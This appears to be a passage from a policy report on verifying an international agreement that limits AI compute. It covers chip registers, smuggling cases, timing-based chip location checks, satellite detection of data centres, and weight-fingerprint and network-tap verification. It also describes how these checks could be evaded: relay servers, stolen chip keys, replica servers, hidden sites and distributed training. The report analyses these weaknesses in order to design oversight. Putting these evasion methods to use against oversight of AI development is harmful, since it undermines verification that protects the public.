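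These totals are estimates rather than counts of chips. To estimate how many chips Nvidia's largest customers bought, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statement that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, adjusts the shares to fit what each company spends on equipment, and converts the revenue into numbers of chips. An inspectorate that could read the invoices would get more accurate figures.

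Knowing who owns a chip also does not show who uses it. Google, for example, uses its chips for its own AI laboratory and its other products, and rents them to outside customers. A useful register would need to list at least the owner and host of each chip, and probably the main tenant.

### Chips that went missing

Chip smuggling to China provides the best available evidence of how a count can fail. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI has collected the court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which cover about 157,000 chips that were allegedly diverted or are missing, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s.

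In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company could not store or use all the servers it was buying. Anyone who compared its orders with the floor space and electricity at its premises would have had good reason to ask questions.

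The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, comes closer to an actual inspection. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. With a gap that large, checking ten chips picked at random from the import records would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But the stocktake could not show where the other 50,000 were, and under Epoch AI's model it is possible that none of them was smuggled. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since told Congress that the company broke no trade laws.

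A single visit may not be enough either. A broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company, which was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI lists the chips as smuggled. A visit establishes where the chips are on one day, and without cameras or later visits the owner can move them the next day undetected.

Nobody knows how many smuggling cases have gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips. It combines this with a separate estimate based on how many dealers there are in China and how much each sells. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

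The 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China seem to be those it bought legally or made itself, so most of the smuggled chips are probably counted among the "other" owners. If so, smuggled chips make up between a fifth and three fifths of China's total, which is a very wide range for anyone who has to agree on a limit. China could narrow the range by ordering owners to declare their smuggled chips. Selling these chips is legal in China, so the government could do this without admitting that anyone had broken Chinese law.

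### Counting performance

A rule that counts every chip as one would treat an old chip and a new one alike, although the new one may do several times as much work. American export controls therefore use total processing performance. Roughly, this is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

total processing performance = peak speed × bits per operation

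An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, but with half as many bits, so the score, unlike a total in FLOP, is the same whichever a developer uses.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI chips, because Chinese companies had been renting them in other countries instead of importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance, and the number of chips needed to reach it depends on the chip model.

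| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 5,100 |
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 750 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold of 750 H100s is low enough to cover sites that could not train a frontier model on their own but could run one for many users.

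The measure ignores memory and the connections between chips. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with earlier export controls, scores about 15 percent as high as an H100 but has faster memory. Memory speed often determines how quickly a model can generate text. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department restricted them in April 2025. Epoch AI counts those chips as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which probably understates their value for inference.

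Officials can add up the scores only if they know which chips a site contains. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau track sales of American chips. Officials could use these records to learn who bought a chip, but not whether the buyer still has it.

### Two plans for a complete register

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition that gathers AI chips into monitored data centres. Owners would have to report their chips, and police and intelligence agencies would look for unreported ones using supply-chain records, electricity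 data, whistleblowers and inspections of suspect sites. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. A chip would have to stay off if inspectors could not verify what it was doing.

Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside the monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two eight-chip servers. A single server with eight B200s exceeds the limit, so many universities and small companies would have to move their machines to monitored sites. Enforcing this limit would also require a near-complete count, since 17 H100s missing from it would be enough for a violation. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and might leak sensitive information.

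The other design is Plan A, the subject of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that slows AI development but lets companies continue under mutual supervision. Astral Codex Ten lists what the deal would demand:

- Chip factories register with the government and admit inspectors.
- Buyers do the same, and need permission to resell.
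- Data centres register too, and have to be very secure against cyberattacks.
- The chips eventually carry software that lets either government stop them.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would move existing chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each could send auditors to the other's sites. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers have customer records for chips held elsewhere.

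The public data are nowhere near that precise for China, where even the total is uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents. Governments would have better records, but they would be looking for chips that someone had deliberately hidden. If China had a total of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 27,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 108 days at 40 percent utilisation. Both chip counts would probably be much larger by 2029. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with this share would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the plan is meant to achieve its aims before then.

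### Would a register be mass surveillance?

Several critics of Plan A called it an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". They argue that a government that has to know where every chip is will end up watching everyone who owns a computer.

Alexander replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and protect their stock, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can read. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they have not turned the country into a police state. Chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies, so he expects them to be easier to regulate. He thinks regulation might raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year.

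The comparison with pharmacies is a fairly good reply to the complaint about ordinary citizens, because hardly anyone owns a $40,000 chip. It fits the rest of the plan less well. Pharmacies are regulated by their own government, while Plan A would admit a rival's auditors and give that rival a switch to turn the chips off. Medicine rules can also tolerate some leakage, since a few stolen boxes of pills do limited harm. An arms agreement may have to be much stricter, which would require more intrusive searches. Alexander also concedes that Plan A would directly restrict freedom in one way, by stopping companies from training new models with published weights after 2030.

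Laptops and phones would stay outside the register for now. The largest training run so far on scattered computers reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, the plan suggests capping it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI. At present growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s.

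## Can chips and data centres be located?

A register shows where each chip should be, but inspectors must still check whether it is there. If the chip is running and connected to a network, they may be able to check remotely by timing its replies. Chips in a secret data centre will not reply, so inspectors have to find the building.

### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips. The satellite signals often do not reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS, an American think tank, prefers to measure how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back:

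1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so

maximum distance = 100 km × round trip in milliseconds

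Suppose an owner has registered a chip in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark is in neighbouring Singapore. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Johor, in Hainan or anywhere else within 3,000 km.

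*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes reply times as one-sided evidence, because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. Inspectors should therefore require a fast reply and investigate any chip that replies slowly or not at all.

A chip's reply will sometimes be slow even when the chip is where its owner says it is, because internet traffic takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. Landmarks close to the data centres reduce this problem. In tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, timing placed one rented chip within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and another within 298 km where the nearest landmark was farther away. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, so with several landmarks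 the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

### How an owner could cheat

An owner could put a computer near the landmark and have it relay the challenge to a chip elsewhere. The extra journey takes time, so a relay cannot hide a chip that is beyond the maximum distance, but it could help hide one within that distance. If inspectors accepted any reply under 25 milliseconds to allow for indirect cable routes, a chip in Hainan could pass the test by using a nearly straight private cable.

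Radio links can be faster than fibre. To allow for any such link, inspectors could assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 150 km of distance for each millisecond of round-trip time. They would then need a reply from Johor within about 13 milliseconds to exclude Hainan. IAPS tested this stricter assumption on real network timings and found that chips in their declared locations might fail the check more than half the time.

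An owner who stole the chip's secret key could defeat the method completely by copying the key to an ordinary computer beside the landmark. That computer would answer promptly while the chip worked in another country, and the landmark would measure the distance to the computer instead of the chip.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising a chip by its physical peculiarities rather than by a key, which an owner with physical access may be able to extract. The method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests. An adversary could also take over a landmark and report false times, so a rival state would probably want landmarks of its own.

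Timing a chip's replies is cheap compared with sending inspectors. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. But a chip cannot reply while it is in a crate, so the method misses smuggling between the factory and the data centre. It also cannot show who is renting a chip.

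Inspectors who visit a site can also be deceived. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers, with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, in place of servers already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching the equipment on and checking the labels for tampering.

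Another proposal is to choose chips at random from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy. Staff there would examine the chip itself, so an owner could not pass the check with a stolen key. Owners already have to remove broken chips. At an American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of a group of 1,056 Nvidia chips a year.

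### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop buyers from diverting exported chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but the act is not yet law.

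The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the owner's inventory. The method would not necessarily have to use timing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, would also have accepted regular site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips.

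In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and possibly infeasible. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Researchers had already demonstrated a basic timing check on H100 chips.

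The act would be only a partial model for a treaty. It applies to American chips sent abroad, but an agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover chips in the United States and chips made in China.

### Nvidia's software and China's objections

Customers can install Nvidia's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, on their servers. In December 2025 an Nvidia official said that the software, then under development, could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. When Nvidia released the product more widely in May 2026, it described inventory, health checks and attestation but did not mention measuring delays. It said that customers could view chips by the physical or cloud location under which they had enrolled them. Inspectors would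 still have to check these locations, because customers declare them.

The software can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not older Hopper chips such as the H100.

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds", cloud companies specialising in AI, outside the United States, and promised to check customers' sites after delivery (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). But it has announced no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips,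 probably around 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

China objected to tracking features in 2025. Its cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether they could serve as backdoors that give the United States access to secure Chinese systems. Nvidia denied this. A timing check does not require the ability to disable a chip, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the act does not require a kill switch.

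China still has reason to be wary, because the chip's maker writes the software that responds to the landmark and could later add other functions. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. China would be more likely to accept timing checks if its own engineers could examine the software and run some of the landmarks.

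### What satellites can recognise

Timing and registers cannot locate chips that nobody has declared. Satellites can search for data centres without the other state's consent, but what they can recognise depends on the site's size. The table combines estimates by Koopmanschap and Barten with the computation each site could do in a year at 40 percent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | FLOP in a year |
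|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for such a small building | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. Removing 10 MW of heat usually takes tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant, although the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual.

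A 1 MW data centre needs no cooling towers, only air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground that many supermarkets and offices also have. At 100 kW, ordinary air conditioning is enough, and 43 percent of American commercial buildings have units of that kind. Sharper photographs from a drone would not help much, because the equipment is the same as in these other buildings. The state being inspected can also refuse to let the drone fly over.

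### A small test of automatic detection

One piece of evidence for a limit near 10 MW is a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to identify data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed every one below. The sample included only four below 10 MW, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and at least one of them was a small university cluster.

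The sample therefore contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. The classifier might recognise a 6 MW site, or it might start to fail at 9 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 and the country had a million large buildings, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings. Satellites are therefore most useful for choosing which buildings to investigate by other means.

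Outsiders can learn a lot about data centres by combining satellite images with building permits and company documents, as Epoch AI has done. Its public catalogue of large data centres covers about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, or roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. According to TechSpot, the catalogue lists an estimated construction cost of $18 billion for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so the 15 percent does not measure how many sites can be found. But those sources exist mainly because the owners were not hiding the sites.

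### Sites that someone has hidden

An owner who wants to hide 10,000 chips could put them underground or in a large factory that already has cooling towers, rather than in a small building where the towers would be conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They estimate that about a million of the world's chips would remain unaccounted for even after a careful search of ownership records, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden site.

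Electricity records could reveal some data centres, because they draw almost the same power day and night, unlike most shops and offices. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably omits many in China. A search for sites as small as 100 kW would have to cover millions of electricity customers in the United States alone.

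Electricity records are most useful together with satellite images. An ordinary-looking warehouse that draws 10 MW all night would be worth a visit, while a smelter with the same demand would not. Getting the records requires the utility's cooperation, and an owner can avoid using a utility by generating power on site. A gas pipeline or fuel deliveries might then reveal the site.

Monitoring network traffic is less promising because a training run's heavy traffic stays inside the building, and the owner can disconnect the training computers from outside networks. Sensors that pick up vibrations from pumps and fans may help confirm that a data centre is underground. But inspectors have to place them nearby, so they need to suspect the site already. The owner can also dampen the vibrations.

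### Purchases, staff and whistleblowers

Buying chips for a hidden site leaves records. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and the ownership of trading companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the group identified $13.4 million worth of chips moving along regional trade routes, equal in value to about 335 H100s. That is a tiny fraction of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, so trade records can expose a route while missing most of the shipments on it. C4ADS also linked purchases worth $4.6 billion to Megaspeed, which was already under investigation and denies wrongdoing.

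A secret project also needs engineers and researchers, and their absence from public work can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a lack of publications is weaker evidence now. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring researchers' employment, among other methods.

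Whistleblowers could report a site that looks normal from the outside. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would reward and protect people who report violations of export controls, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). An employee who exposed a secret government project would run much greater risks, especially in a country where the government controls the courts and the press. Small sites also have fewer employees who could report them.

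### What an undetected site could do

A site with 10,000 H100s, running at about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, could do 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is more than the American reporting threshold, and more than Anthropic used for most of the models it released in 2026. An owner who hid 100,000 chips could do ten times as much.

These totals assume every chip spends the whole year on one training run. A real project also needs chips for experiments, and its researchers may not know Anthropic's methods, so it would probably get a weaker model from the same computation. But it could take two years, or switch to faster 8-bit arithmetic.

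The strictest proposals would be much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that 100 H100s would exceed in about nine months. Those chips would fit in a shipping container that looks from the outside like any other with air conditioning.

### Spreading the training over several sites

A developer could also divide the chips among several small sites, but communication between the sites would slow training. In ordinary training, all the chips have to exchange their proposed changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, this is about 200 gigabytes for each site, which takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection. If a step takes 10 seconds to calculate, the chips would be idle 94 percent of the time.

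Researchers have developed methods that let each site train separately for many steps before combining the results. If the sites exchange data every 500 steps, they calculate for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, which wastes only about 3 percent of the time. But the sites' copies of the model become different between exchanges, so the model may learn somewhat less from each operation.

Training runs spread across many sites have so far fallen well short of producing a hidden frontier model. Plan A puts the largest at 0.1 percent of frontier scale. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used computers around the world to further train a 32-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning. These runs often rely on volunteers with mixed equipment, so a state with matching chips and its own cables could probably do more.

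China may have cables suitable for training AI across distant data centres. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that in December 2025 China switched on a computing network linking 40 cities, with a claimed 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the figure means little without knowing what kind of training it refers to. A secret project might not be able to use the network's roughly 55,000 km of optical fibre without attracting attention.

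Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the model spends much of the time generating text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer who generates the text on monitored chips, where it looks like ordinary inference, and hides only the chips that update the weights. The hidden chips might be 5 percent of the total, so a developer using 100,000 chips would have to hide 5,000, which draw about 5 MW. The developer would also have to move the generated text out of the monitored site and new weights back in, and inspectors might notice these transfers.

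Dividing a site makes each part harder to recognise but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they had a 5 percent chance of discovering any one site in a year, through an informant or a suspicious purchase, they would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of ten sites and a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of 100. In practice, the chance for each site falls as the sites get smaller. Still, finding one could expose the rest if they share suppliers, staff or cables. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each are probably a more realistic threat than 100 containers, and their cooling equipment would be hard to tell from a hotel's in satellite images.

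### Whether the hidden stock would shrink

Supporters of a chip register can reply that tracking each new chip from the factory would stop the secret stock from growing, so inspectors would not need to find every hidden site at once. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors would then have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million, or 0.5 percent. If the declared stock doubles every year, the hidden share falls to about 0.06 percent after three years.

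The hidden chips would last much longer. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, a site with 10,000 chips would still have about 9,800 after five years. Better training methods would also let the owner do more with them. If methods improved threefold each year and the owner learned of the improvements, then after two years a year's work on 10,000 H100s would achieve as much as about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the original methods.

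Tracking new chips is therefore a good defence against a secret project that has to overtake the rest of the world, as long as the declared stock keeps growing. It is a much weaker defence against a project that only has to reach a certain dangerous ability. If an agreement halted chip production, the hidden share of chips would barely fall.

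## Can inspectors verify what chips are computing?

An inspector standing beside a rack of H100s can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An agreement might allow inference but ban training, or allow training up to a threshold. The owner would then declare what the chips are doing, and inspectors would have to check the declaration without seeing the weights, training data or code, because no company or government would show these to a rival.

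### Fingerprints of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design that later work has built on. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Each chip stores fingerprints of the weights in its memory, the developer keeps a record of the training, and governments keep a register of chips. Inspectors pick chips from the register, read the fingerprints and make the developer show which training run produced them.

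Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the settings and to the training data in the order of use.
2. During training, the developer saves all the weights every 100 steps. These checkpoints, the data and the settings together form the training transcript.
3. At a random moment, after step 437, the built-in software of one chip pauses the work and hashes the part of the model's weights that the chip holds. The chip stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it, and the owner keeps a copy of those weights.
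4. Some weeks later, inspectors happen to select this chip. They check its serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hash.
5. The developer loads the saved weights and the transcript into a computer that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The computer checks them against the recorded hashes.
6. The computer starts from the checkpoint at step 400, repeats steps 401 to 437 with the declared data, and compares the result with the weights from the chip. It also repeats another stretch, such as steps 701 to 800.
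7. If everything fits, the computer checks the rule itself. It can add up the training compute, search the data for forbidden material or test the finished model. The inspectors learn only whether the model complied.

The computer repeats 137 of the 1,000 steps here, and in a real training run it could repeat a much smaller share. A rerun never gives exactly the same weights, so the comparison allows a small distance. Suppose the chip held only three weights, 0.4811, −0.2030 and 0.7702, and the rerun gives 0.4812, −0.2031 and 0.7700. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

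√(0.0001² + 0.0001² + 0.0002²) ≈ 0.00024

The record passes with a tolerance of 0.001. A real chip holds millions or billions of weights, so a false record has practically no chance of matching by accident.

A large training run leaves fingerprints on many chips, and inspectors need to find only one fingerprint. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run, assuming that each chip works at full speed and stores a fingerprint every ten days on average.

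| Training run (FLOP) | H100s that could do it in a year | Checks a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Checks a year if the owner has 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

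For an owner with 100,000 chips, sixty checks a year are enough to catch a run slightly above the American threshold. Enforcing the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would require checking roughly 8 percent of those chips every year. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA's 280, could catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. That estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which together would have about one and a half times the computing power of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

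These figures apply to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a fingerprint from the lawful first half doesn't prove a violation. They also depend on chips that store fingerprints reliably. Shavit accepted that a state with unlimited physical access could undermine a chip's security, and relied on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Many older chips lack the necessary features. AI chips also run other programs, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, so the guarantee would not cover them.

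### Is the training record genuine?

The hardest problem Shavit left open is how to recognise a false transcript. The technique of repeating short stretches of training comes from proof of learning, a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to settle who owns a model. Other researchers soon produced false records that passed its checks. Detecting a false transcript is harder in arms control, because the developer has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the training cost.

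Inspectors have some advantages too. A developer who commits to the data before training cannot choose different data afterwards to fit a fingerprint. Inspectors can also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so the developer has to submit the record without knowing how they will examine it.

Later in 2023 Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud proposed a test that takes less computation, as part of a method they called proof of training data. A model tends to predict a text unusually well just after training on it. If the developer says the model trained on certain texts just before a checkpoint, inspectors can look for this effect in the checkpoint without repeating the training. The test gives evidence that the model trained on the data, but not mathematical proof.

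The scheme works poorly for reinforcement learning because the model generates much of its own data during training, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. This gap was small in 2023 but is large now that companies use so much computation for reinforcement learning.

### Why identical runs give different numbers

Recomputing a sample is simpler for inference than for training, because a reply depends only on the model, the prompt and the settings, not on months of earlier steps. In both cases, the second run may differ from the first.

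Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A chip adds thousands of numbers at a time, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the model is divided among chips, and how many requests the chips process together. These differences build up from step to step in training, and even a tiny difference during inference can change the rest of the reply.

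A checker can keep such a difference from spreading by testing the declared reply instead of generating a new one. The checker gives the model the declared prompt and reply, and works out at each position whether the model could have chosen the next token. A mismatch at one token then doesn't cause mismatches at later ones. This is also faster than generating a reply, because a chip can process all the tokens of a known text at once.

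DiFR, a method from 2025, checks whether replies came from the declared model. In its developers' test against a copy of the model compressed to four bits, it ranked a genuine reply above one from the copy more than 99.9 percent of the time after 300 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues used a similar check, meant to stop thieves from hiding stolen weights in replies, on a model with 30 billion weights. It cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent.

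Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 100 false alarms in a million checks. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya (2026) expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but cheats would be less likely to be caught if inspectors got used to dismissing mismatches as faults. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the normal error rate first and agree on how to investigate anything unusual.

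It may also be possible to remove the differences. The owner would record everything that affects the rounding, of which only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and would have to avoid programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A computer with different chips can then use the record to imitate the original order of additions and get exactly the same numbers. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, using software that is not yet optimized for speed.

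Recomputation can show that a declared model produced a particular reply. FlashProve's proofs can show this without a shared computer, but they require much more computation and work only for whole-number arithmetic. Neither method shows whether the same chips also did something the owner did not declare.

### Recording what goes in and out

Inspectors could look for undeclared work by recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with network taps, devices that copy the signal in a cable. A tap hashes the traffic continuously and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner stores the traffic itself.

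Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner must load the matching traffic into a secure computer on the site, which checks it against the hashes. The computer then runs the declared model on the incoming prompts to check whether the model produces the outgoing replies. If a group of chips sent out 500 MB in an hour and the declared work accounts for only 400 MB, the owner must explain the rest. A missing record counts as a failed check.

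Much of the equipment for copying network traffic already exists. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the initial cost of tapping a data centre's outside links is less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the data centre, or under $100,000 for a $1 billion site. Cables inside the building carry far more data and are much harder to tap.

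Network taps suit inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a large model without exchanging much data with other groups, so taps around each group would record the prompts and replies. A large training run may use the whole building, so inspectors would have to treat the building as one group or tap its internal cables.

The method assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables. Guards and sensors would have to watch for other routes, such as radio signals. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep any hidden channel below about a kilobit a second, but not to eliminate it. At that speed, it would take more than 250 years to send out a terabyte of weights. But the channel could carry about 11 MB a day, which is thousands of pages of text. The taps would therefore give better assurance against moving a model than against secretly using one.

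Ulyssean built a prototype of a physical tap in 2025, and the British hardware company Amodo Design built one in 2026. A treaty would need a simple device that hashes traffic at full speed and runs no software that anyone could tamper with. Cankaya knows of research on such hardware but no commercial product.

### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

Inspectors could limit the traffic between machines instead of recording it. Copies of a model on different machines have to exchange data during training but can work alone during inference, so a slow connection should allow inference but make large-scale training impractical.

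In July, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*) measured the traffic between two machines, each with two A100 chips, during different kinds of work.

| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB a second |
| Training with an exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB a second |
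| Answering in text | About 10 KB a second |

One proposal would limit data transfer to 1 MB a second. One of the models trained has 8 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the changes from each step come to 16 GB, which would take almost four and a half hours to send at that rate. Training that exchanged data only every 500 steps sent about 1 percent as much in total, but its bursts were still far above the limit.

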